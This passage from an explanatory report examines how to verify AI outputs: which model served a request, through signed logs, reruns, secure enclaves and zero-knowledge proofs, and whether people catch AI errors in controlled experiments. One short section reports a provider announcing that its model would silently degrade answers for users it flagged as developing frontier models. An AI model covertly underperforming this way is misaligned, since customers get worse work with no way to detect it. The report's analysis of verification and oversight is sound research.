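| Concept bottleneck | The named features, by looking at the image | How the network detected them, and what else their scores carry |
| Network that compares image parts | Whether the matched parts look alike | Why the network counts them as similar |
| Saliency map | Where the network is sensitive to changes, if the method is sound | What the network does with that part of the image |
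| LIME or SHAP | The weights, by running the method again with access to the model | What would happen if a particular input changed |
| Counterfactual | Whether the stated change reverses the decision, by running the model again | Whether an easier change would do, and whether the decision was right |
| Inspection of internals | Whether changing a feature changes this answer, with access to the parameters | The rest of the calculation, and whether the answer is true |

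## Showing which system produced an output

A readable points score helps an applicant only if the lender used it. If a regulator approves one model and the lender runs another, the applicant will contest the wrong calculation. Customers of AI services have a similar problem. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists ways a provider can save money without customers noticing, such as running a smaller model, storing the model's weights less precisely, dropping the start of a long conversation, or reusing the answer to an earlier, similar request. An auditor who tested a model in March needs to know whether customers in June still get that version. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving which version is running as commercially useful and apparently feasible with current methods.

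Sometimes a provider announces that it may change the service in certain cases, but doesn't tell customers when it does so. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, Anthropic said in its documentation for Claude Fable that it would silently degrade the model's behavior if a classifier detected that the model was being used to develop frontier language models. If the classifier misjudged a request, the customer would get worse answers and have no way to tell.

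### Detecting a swapped model from its answers

A customer can compare answers to check whether a provider has swapped in a cheaper model, but benchmark scores are a weak test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that models generally scored about as well after quantization, which rounds the weights so that they take up less memory. A provider could also make the swap harder to detect by sending only some requests to the cheaper model.

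*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test for auditors who have an authentic copy of the model. For example, an auditor generates 99 answers to a prompt with her copy, gives them and the provider's answer numerical scores, and finds where the provider's answer ranks. If the provider runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. If its answers to many prompts cluster at one end, its model or settings differ. The test can't show which model wrote a particular answer, and outsiders can't use it on a closed model because they have no authentic copy.

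Four other methods provide evidence about a single output, if the provider cooperates.

| Method | What it shows | What the checker has to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed log | Who made the record, and that nobody has changed it since | The signer's honesty | Almost nothing |
| Running the model again | This model gives this output for these inputs | The copy of the model and whoever reruns it | One more run |
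| Secure hardware | The chip loaded this software | The chip's maker and design | Special hardware |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model gives this output for these inputs | The cryptography, the checking program and the source of the commitment | About 40 to 95 times the computing, in the newest systems |

### Signed logs

For each decision, a lender can record the time, the inputs, the output and a hash of the model (a short fingerprint computed from its weights). It signs the record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the lender signed this record and that nobody has altered it since. If each record also contains a hash of the previous one, deleting a record leaves a mismatch in the next. The lender could still recompute all the hashes and sign the records again, so it should send the latest hash to an outsider every day.

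A signed record can still be false. Song points out that a signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. For example, a lender that runs model B can sign an entry naming model A. A log like this, which Cybercheck didn't keep, is still useful because it prevents the lender from changing its account later and shows an investigator what to rerun.

### Running the model again

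An auditor with the model and the recorded inputs can run the model again and compare the results. This works well for a points score, but a language model may produce different text from the same inputs.

The first is deliberate. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually draws one at random. Recording the seed, the number that determines the random draws, makes it possible to repeat them.

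The other reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of additions still affects the result, and that order can depend on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. The differences are tiny and matter only when two candidates for the next token are almost tied. But if rounding changes one token in 5,000, about 18% of 1,000-token replies will differ somewhere (1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰), and each changed token can alter everything after it.

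Exact reproduction therefore requires the same weights, full prompt (including any hidden instructions), sampling rule, seed, and order and rounding of every operation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) meets the last requirement by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic with a fixed rule for every rounding. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the converted and original versions had the same most likely token at 86.3% of positions in a test text. Because the converted model is slightly different, a lender would have to evaluate it separately.

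Auditors can also accept small differences. A method called TOPLOC compares fingerprints of the model's internal values and allows for rounding differences. But like any rerun, it requires the weights, which providers of closed models won't give their customers. A customer could instead pay several companies to run the same model and investigate any differences in their answers. Woodcock and colleagues object that this assumes the companies' failures are unrelated, when cloud services often use the same hardware and software.

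### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or change. In a process called remote attestation, the chip computes a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. A customer compares this hash with that of the published software before sending any data.

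An enclave is useful when neither side wants to show the other its material. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells such systems, describes an audit in which the auditor puts a test into the enclave, the laboratory puts in its model weights, and the auditor receives only the results. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement, in which only servers verified as trustworthy can read the encrypted data.

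With attestation, the customer has to trust the chip's maker, its firmware and its resistance to physical attack instead of the provider's word. If the provider extracted a signing key from a chip in its own building, it could attest to software that never ran. Attestation covers only what the chip measured. If the approved program reads its weights from a disk without checking their hash, the provider can swap the weights and the attestation will still be valid. Song adds that the method ties providers to particular graphics processors (GPUs) and doesn't extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips.

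### How a zero-knowledge proof of inference works

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a model with certain weights produces a given output from a given input. The customer needs neither the weights nor trusted hardware. The details vary, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. The provider converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, since the proof needs an exact rule for every step.
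2. It computes a commitment to the weights and publishes it. It can't later find different weights that match the commitment, and a hiding commitment reveals nothing about them.
3. It runs the model on the customer's request and commits to the intermediate results as well.
4. It expresses the calculation as equations that hold only if every step is right. Awkward functions, such as exponentials, become lookups in a fixed table.
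5. It tests the equations at random points and puts the results in the proof. The tests of matrix products use the same idea as Freivalds' test. The random numbers come from a hash of everything committed so far, so the provider can't settle on them first and then fit false values to them.
6. The customer runs a checking program on the commitment, her request, the reply and the proof.

A flaw in the equations can make the whole proof worthless. For speed, Sable calculates with remainders after division by a prime number, 2,130,706,433, so large totals wrap around like hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. A provider could exploit this to pass off a wrong total as correct. Solberg therefore limits the size of the numbers and proves that no total can wrap around within these limits. LEDA's pairing checker had a similar gap.

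### The largest models proved

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes zkLLM as the first system to prove the output of a model with 13 billion parameters, which took just under 15 minutes. It also reports that zkPyTorch took 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* warns that the 2025 preprint behind the zkPyTorch figure describes no experimental setup.

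The largest model proved since then is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for any one token. Anthropic and partners in academia and industry proved it with FlashProve, a prototype released on November 2, 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, worked with a 70-billion-parameter model but proved only a few parts of the calculation.

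| System | Model | What it proved | Proving time | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | The token after a 1,024-token text | About 9 seconds per text, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Seal, Then Sample | Llama-2, 70 billion | 5 of 163 parts of one run | 21 minutes | 4.5 MB | 46 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | A whole run of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | 19 seconds |

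FlashProve needs roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary processing, and Sable needs 41 to 50 times as much as its own whole-number version. Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, which is trivial for a mortgage decision but far too expensive for casual chat.

### What can go wrong with a proof

The customer has to get the commitment from someone other than the provider. Otherwise the provider can commit to a cheaper model and correctly prove that this model wrote the answer. Lim and Yong write that a commitment binds particular weights, "not a marketing name." Anyone can recompute the commitment for an open model, but for a closed model, an auditor with access to the weights has to vouch for it.

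A provider also can't simply add proofs to the service it already runs. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated with ordinary arithmetic matched the choices of FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. The provider would have to serve the whole-number version instead. FlashProve's looser rule accepts some differences, but a proof under that rule doesn't establish how the text was generated.

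Proofs can also reveal confidential details of the model. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal all of the model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture. Its designers have proved in Lean that the protocol is secure, but that guarantee does not cover the fast program that customers would normally use to check proofs.

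Proving only a sample of the calculation takes less computation but gives much weaker assurance. Lim and Yong always prove the first and last parts of the run, plus three chosen at random from the other 161. A single false part among those 161 goes undetected with probability 158/161, or about 98%. If the provider's own commitments determine the sample, the provider can try again until the sample misses the false part. Each attempt took only 12.5 milliseconds on a small model. An outsider should therefore supply the random numbers after the provider has made its commitments. Song's design also uses samples so that providers can keep their ordinary arithmetic. Under its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass.

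### A lender proves a refusal

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a secret formula:

score = 40 + 2 × years in current job − 15 × late payments.

The lender approves anyone with at least 50 points. In January it gives a regulator a commitment to its scoring formula and the cutoff. In March Ms. Novak applies. Her file records eight years in her job and one late payment, so she scores 40 + 16 − 15 = 41, and the lender refuses her. It sends her a proof of the claim "The committed model, given eight years and one late payment, returns 'refuse.'" She checks the proof against the commitment the regulator holds.

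Suppose Ms. Novak's file had recorded no late payments. The committed model would give her 56 points and approve her. If the lender had secretly raised the cutoff to 60, it would refuse her but could not produce a valid proof for the refusal, because the commitment fixes the cutoff at 50. The proof would also fail if an employee had changed "approve" to "refuse" after the model ran. She can rule out both possibilities without seeing the formula.

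But the proof doesn't show that the lender used the model when it made the decision. An employee could have refused her out of prejudice in March and run the model only when she complained. Lim and Yong make the same point about language models, where proving a replay is no evidence that the earlier run took place. A signed log from March would help show that the lender ran the model then.

The proof also doesn't show that the refusal was right. If the late payment belongs to someone else with Ms. Novak's name, the proof is still valid, because the model does refuse an applicant with one late payment. She can find this error only because the claim states the inputs, and she needs her bank records to prove it. The proof would also pass if the 15-point penalty were far too harsh, or if the lender had committed to a formula that takes points off for maternity leave. It doesn't show whether she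 would have repaid the loan, either.

The lender could use a second proof to show that the same model approves an applicant with eight years and no late payments. Ms. Novak would then know that correcting her file would reverse the decision. The EU's Court of Justice has suggested that companies may have to give people this kind of information, and the lender could prove it without publishing the formula. To show how the model treats men and women, the lender would have to prove the results for many applications. If it published the formula instead, Ms. Novak could work out all of these results by hand.

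### Does this solve the black-box problem?

Chainlink, a company whose software connects blockchains to outside data, claims in *Understanding Verifiable AI* that verifiable AI "solves the AI black box problem by providing transparency". In its example, a bank gives a loan applicant proof that the bank used an "approved, unbiased algorithm".

Ms. Novak's proof supports only part of this. Calling the model "approved" is justified if the regulator examined it before registering the commitment. The proof doesn't show that the model is "unbiased", because no step compares how it treats different groups. It doesn't make the model transparent either. The model is still a black box to her, because a zero-knowledge proof is designed to keep the formula hidden.

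Chainlink's *Verifiable AI vs Trusted AI* goes further, claiming that cryptography can prove AI outputs "are correct". This wording conflates two questions that Woodcock and colleagues separate: whether a computer ran a given program, and whether the program does what it should. A proof of inference shows only that the computer ran the program. If a language model invents a penicillin allergy for Mrs. Lee, the provider can prove that the committed model wrote it, but the pharmacist still has to check her record. Both Chainlink pages carry a notice that a language model wrote them or substantially helped write them, and that they may contain errors.

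The pages also claim, more narrowly, that a proof can show that a specific model produced a result from specific data. That claim is sound, and it matters when a company keeps its model secret, because others can then check that the company used a particular model without seeing the model itself. Before paying for such a system, a buyer should ask for the exact statement the proof establishes and check whether it includes words like "unbiased" or "accurate". If those words appear only in the brochure, the proof doesn't cover those properties, and someone still has to test for them.

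## Testing whether people catch the errors

Even when a discharge summary has a quotation beside every claim, a patient can go home with the wrong dose if the pharmacist doesn't catch the error. She may skip the quotations because she is short of time or because the system was right yesterday, or she may read them and miss the discrepancy. The hospital can find out how often this happens only by giving its pharmacists outputs with known errors and counting how many they catch. Tests on other people are a weaker guide, because whether someone can verify an output depends on what they know and how much time they have.

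### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a research database. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The team read these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested their method with people. A news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, gives the count as 126.

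The true share is probably higher. The search terms didn't include "user study", a very common name for such a test, so the search would miss even a large experiment whose abstract uses that name. An earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, cited by Suh and colleagues, found that one in five included tests with users.

Many of the tests in the 128 papers were weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, which doesn't test whether they would catch its errors.

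### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

The best-known experiments used simulated models or ones that are now far out of date, so their percentages don't apply to current systems, which make fewer and often subtler mistakes. The experiments are still useful because the researchers knew which outputs were wrong and varied what people saw.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, compared AI explanations with a confidence score alone. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law-school admission test. About 100 people completed each version. The AI was roughly as accurate as people working alone, so neither could gain much by simply deferring to the other. Every assisted group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted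 the words that had influenced the AI, and for the law-school questions it was a short written argument.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People reached 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlighting. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the score alone on any of the three tasks. The score was useful here because participants had the whole review and could read it more carefully when the AI was unsure. A teacher who gets 87% from an AI-writing detector has no comparable text to check.

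The averages also hid opposite effects on the beer reviews and law-school questions, where explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5%. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have stopped trusting the AI.

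People may also ignore an explanation because the answer is already on the screen. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to prevent this with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to choose first and could then change their answer, had to wait 30 seconds, or saw the suggestion only if they asked for it. As a group, these three designs reduced overreliance, but people still followed some wrong suggestions that they would have avoided alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others.

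In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) point out that such hurdles also lead people to reject more of the AI's correct suggestions. They instead tried making the evidence easier to check. In five studies with 731 people in total, a simulated AI named one of four exits from a maze and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the path it drew went through a wall.

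The drawn path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Describing the same path in words ("left, up, right") worked no better than giving no path. When the part of the path beyond the wall appeared in blue, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. An employer can therefore influence how many errors people catch by changing the rewards and the time allowed, as well as the design.

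Written explanations by language models had a worse effect. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 people claims about facts in Wikipedia. Half the claims were false, and all were written to be hard to judge. One group saw explanations by GPT-3.5, which gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. Another saw ten Wikipedia passages without a verdict.

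| What people saw | Accuracy on all claims | When the explanation was right | When the explanation was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | Not compared |
| Ten passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

The explanation saved time and led to the same overall accuracy as the passages, but when it was wrong, people who relied on it were right less than half the time. A more accurate model would hide this problem. If the model were right 95% of the time and the rates in the table stayed the same, people with explanations would be right on 84% of all claims and people with passages on 78%. But people with explanations would still misjudge about two-thirds of the claims the model got wrong.

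Si and colleagues also tried showing people the model's arguments for both sides, and showing them the explanation together with the passages. Both methods reduced overreliance, but neither made people more accurate than the passages alone did. With only 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. Teams tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better. Adding an explanation or a confidence score made no significant difference on average. But that average includes both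 explanations that let people check an answer and explanations that don't, and under Fok and Weld's thesis only the first kind should help.

### Passages, citations and AI explanations in newer studies

Many offices now use AI to extract facts from documents into a table. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of evidence for checking those facts. The researchers asked 162 members of the public to check an AI's answers about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the answer, and a third saw a written explanation from a language model instructed to justify the answer. The same model had produced the answers, although the researchers told participants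 that a different AI would check them.

| Evidence | Seconds per judgment | Accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 41% | 2% |

The last two columns follow from the accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people with the AI explanation caught barely half as many errors as people with the paragraphs. They also trusted the original answers more, although they didn't trust the explanation more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs.

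People shown the paragraphs were more suspicious than people shown the full article, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Averaging the share of wrong answers caught and the share of correct answers accepted gives about 82% for both the article and the paragraphs, and 69% for the AI explanation. Accepting every answer would give 50%. The paragraphs saved time, but people with the full article tended to be more accurate on lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article.

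Citations let people check an answer, but people may not use them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding and colleagues gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, and sometimes chose the citations at random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones, but less trust when they had checked the citations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones.

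These two findings are compatible because Ding and colleagues asked people how much they trusted an answer, while Kim and colleagues observed whether people used it. Someone may be reassured by a row of links, then open one and find that it doesn't support the answer. A developer who measures only trust could mistake that reassurance for a benefit.

Visual evidence can reassure people in the same way. *VArify* (2026), a paper on checking AI answers in food science, cites a study of experts on knowledge graphs, which are diagrams of linked facts. Even these experts could trust wrong answers too much when a helpful-looking visualization came with them.

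### Tests with doctors

Trained clinicians can also miss AI errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with X-rays. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate without AI. A good model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it also highlighted parts of the X-ray. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and highlighting didn't significantly reduce the drop.

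A small trial from 2025 had similar results with a chatbot. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others, even though they could ignore the advice and consult other sources. A warning that AI makes mistakes, or even a course on using it, is therefore probably not enough protection.

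Neither experiment involved real patients. On a ward, a doctor can examine the patient again or ask a colleague, but she is also interrupted and has other patients waiting. Without a test in a hospital, it's hard to know whether doctors there would catch more or fewer errors than in the experiments.

### Why an explanation helps in one experiment and misleads in another

The drawn paths in the hard mazes reduced overreliance, while GPT-3.5's explanations increased it. Much of the difference comes from how easily people can spot a wrong explanation. Anyone can see when a drawn path crosses a wall, but a reader who doesn't already know the subject needs another source to find the flaw in a written argument for a wrong answer. The Google DeepMind fact-checking experiment found the same contrast between showing quotations and adding the AI's own reasoning and verdict.

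The difficulty of the task without help also matters. Following a path through a small maze takes about as much effort as solving it, so people gain little from being shown the path. Highlighted words in a beer review save no effort, because people still have to read the rest.

Some disagreements come from the choice of measure. If an AI is right 90% of the time and people on their own are right 70% of the time, an explanation that persuades them to accept every answer raises their accuracy to 90%. The experimenter may report a success even though nobody catches an error and the AI alone would be just as accurate.

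The detection rate also depends on whose responses a study counts. Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who appeared not to have opened the evidence. That is reasonable when comparing kinds of evidence, but it means their figures describe people who opened it. In an office where half the staff never open the evidence, the detection rate could be much lower.

### When output grows faster than review

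Most experiments let people take as long as they need, but AI also increases the amount of material to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before accepting. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI wasn't the only cause, and the paper's main estimate is that AI itself increased output by 46%.

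The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review on average.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Before the increase, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. For each of those 100, the same teams later produced about 3.1, so the total rose to about 310, of which roughly 99 had no human review. Reviewers did more work, but the extra work was mostly approving changes without comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout.

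The company saw no clear decline in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. This is reassuring about sudden failures, but developers can reverse a faulty change only after someone notices the fault. Because nobody planted errors, we can't tell from these figures whether reviewers became worse at finding errors, whether the automated reviews made up for it, or whether there were fewer errors to find. He and colleagues also warn that developers chose when to start using AI, and that the company was unusually well placed to benefit from it.

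In other projects, the amount of review that AI-written code gets seems to vary. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without any explicit review. These findings can both be true because an analysis of review conversations leaves out changes that nobody discussed.

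An organization should therefore multiply the detection rate by the share of outputs that people review to get the share of all errors caught. If reviewers look at 89% of outputs and catch 60% of the errors in those, they catch 53% of all errors. If they look at only 68% and catch 50% because they are rushed, they catch 34%. If output also triples and the system's error rate stays the same, the number of missed errors rises more than fourfold, from 47 to 198 for every 100 errors the system made before.

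Automated review can reduce these numbers, but it needs its own test with planted errors, especially if the same model writes and reviews the work. Otherwise, the organization can check the most harmful claims first, hire more reviewers, or produce no more than its reviewers can check.

### How to run a test

A hospital that wants to know whether its pharmacists catch errors in AI-written summaries could proceed as follows.

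1. **Collect outputs and establish the truth.** Take copies of summaries for past patients and have two experienced people check them thoroughly against the records. Never plant errors in a summary that someone might use for treatment.
2. **Plant realistic errors.** Use mistakes the system has really made, if there are enough. Otherwise, have a model write plausible wrong answers, as Irons and colleagues did, and edit them so that their length and style give nothing away. Include omissions, such as a stopped blood thinner that the summary doesn't mention.
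3. **Produce the evidence again for each error.** If the summary now gives a wrong dose, the system has to find a quotation or compute a score for that wrong dose. A quotation left over from the correct version would make the error too easy to spot.
4. **Compare three versions.** Assign pharmacists at random to see the bare answer, the answer with a score, or the answer with evidence. Give all of them the access to records and the amount of time that they have at work.
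5. **Record every decision.** Count the errors caught and the correct outputs rejected, and measure the time, including time spent on outputs that the pharmacist judged wrongly. Note which error she caught, since someone who rejects a summary because of an innocent sentence hasn't found the wrong dose.
6. **Record whether people looked at the evidence.** For *The Decision to Verify* (2026), researchers logged the web pages that 199 people opened while using a chatbot that was right half the time. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that people who rely heavily on an AI and seldom check it may be over-relying even when the usual measures look fine.

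A score-only group is worth including because a score is easy to produce and, in the beer-review experiment, worked as well as an explanation. If people shown the evidence don't catch more errors than this group, the developer has no reason to claim that the evidence improves checking.

Some outputs are too open-ended to simply accept or reject. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which people completed tasks with a chatbot and a search engine side by side. The researchers planted plausible false information in the chatbot's answers and measured how much of it ended up in the participants' finished work. A hospital could run the same test on doctors who write letters with AI.

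Planted errors should be about as common as errors in real use, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a tool in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in a hundred did. A test in which 30% of outputs are wrong will therefore probably overstate how many errors people catch in a system that is wrong 1% of the time. Pharmacists may also pay more attention because they know they are being tested.

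### How many errors to plant

Suppose the hospital wants to tell a detection rate of 60% with bare answers from 80% with evidence. The usual formula for the number of planted errors that each group has to judge is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The value 1.96 sets the risk of declaring a difference where there is none at 5%. The value 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of finding a difference of this size if it exists. With *p*₁ = 0.6 and *p*₂ = 0.8,

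*n* = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.16) / 0.04 = 78.5,

so each group needs 79. Smaller differences require many more. To tell 70% from 80%, each group would have to judge 291 planted errors.

The formula assumes that the judgments are independent, but a careless pharmacist will tend to miss several errors. If each person judges *m* errors and ρ is the correlation between one person's judgments, the required number of judgments must be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With ten errors each and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.9, so each group needs 150 judgments, or about 15 pharmacists instead of eight. If one output in ten is wrong, each pharmacist has to check 100 outputs to meet ten errors. The hospital should also use many different errors, because it would learn little about other mistakes from 150 judgments of one wrong dose.

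Few hospitals can spare 45 pharmacists. A smaller hospital can have each pharmacist check some summaries with evidence and others without, in random order, and compare how often she catches the errors each way. This removes much of the effect of some pharmacists being more careful than others. No pharmacist should see the same summary twice, since she may remember the error.

### Working out what the results mean

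Suppose 10% of a system's outputs are wrong and people catch 60% of those. They then accept the other 40%, so 0.10 × 0.40 = 4% of all outputs are wrong but accepted, or 40 out of every 1,000. Raising the detection rate to 80% would halve that number. Reducing the system's error rate to 5% would also halve it, provided people stayed as alert when errors became rarer.

Accuracy is a poor summary of such a test. A reviewer who accepts all 1,000 outputs without reading them is 90% accurate but catches none of the 100 errors. A reviewer who catches 80 of the errors but also rejects 15% of the 900 correct outputs is only 84.5% accurate, yet may well be more useful to an employer.

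The best design depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The following table applies the rates from the experiment on threatened animals to 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. It leaves out the checkers' time.

| Evidence | Errors accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Cost at $1,000 per error and $20 per rejection | Cost at $20 for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 26 | 81 | $27,620 | $2,140 |
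| Three paragraphs | 19 | 144 | $21,880 | $3,260 |
| AI explanation | 59 | 18 | $59,360 | $1,540 |

If accepting an error could do serious harm, as with a wrong dose, the paragraphs are the best choice and the AI explanation is by far the worst. If accepting an error does no more harm than an unnecessary rejection, as might be true for a list of articles for casual reading, the explanation is the best choice. The rates come from members of the public reading short articles, so a hospital would have to replace them with its own.

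When people miss too many errors, the remedy depends on what they did. If they never opened the evidence, the system could display it next to the claim, or ask for their own judgment before showing the AI's answer. If they opened it but overlooked the discrepancy, a shorter quotation or a highlighted number may help. If they dropped a correct suspicion after reading an explanation, the developer should try removing the verdict and showing only the source. Each change needs another test, because a remedy that works with one group can fail with another.

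A hospital should also repeat the test when the workload changes or when it installs a new model, which may make different kinds of errors. A detection rate measured when pharmacists had ten minutes per summary doesn't apply once they have five.
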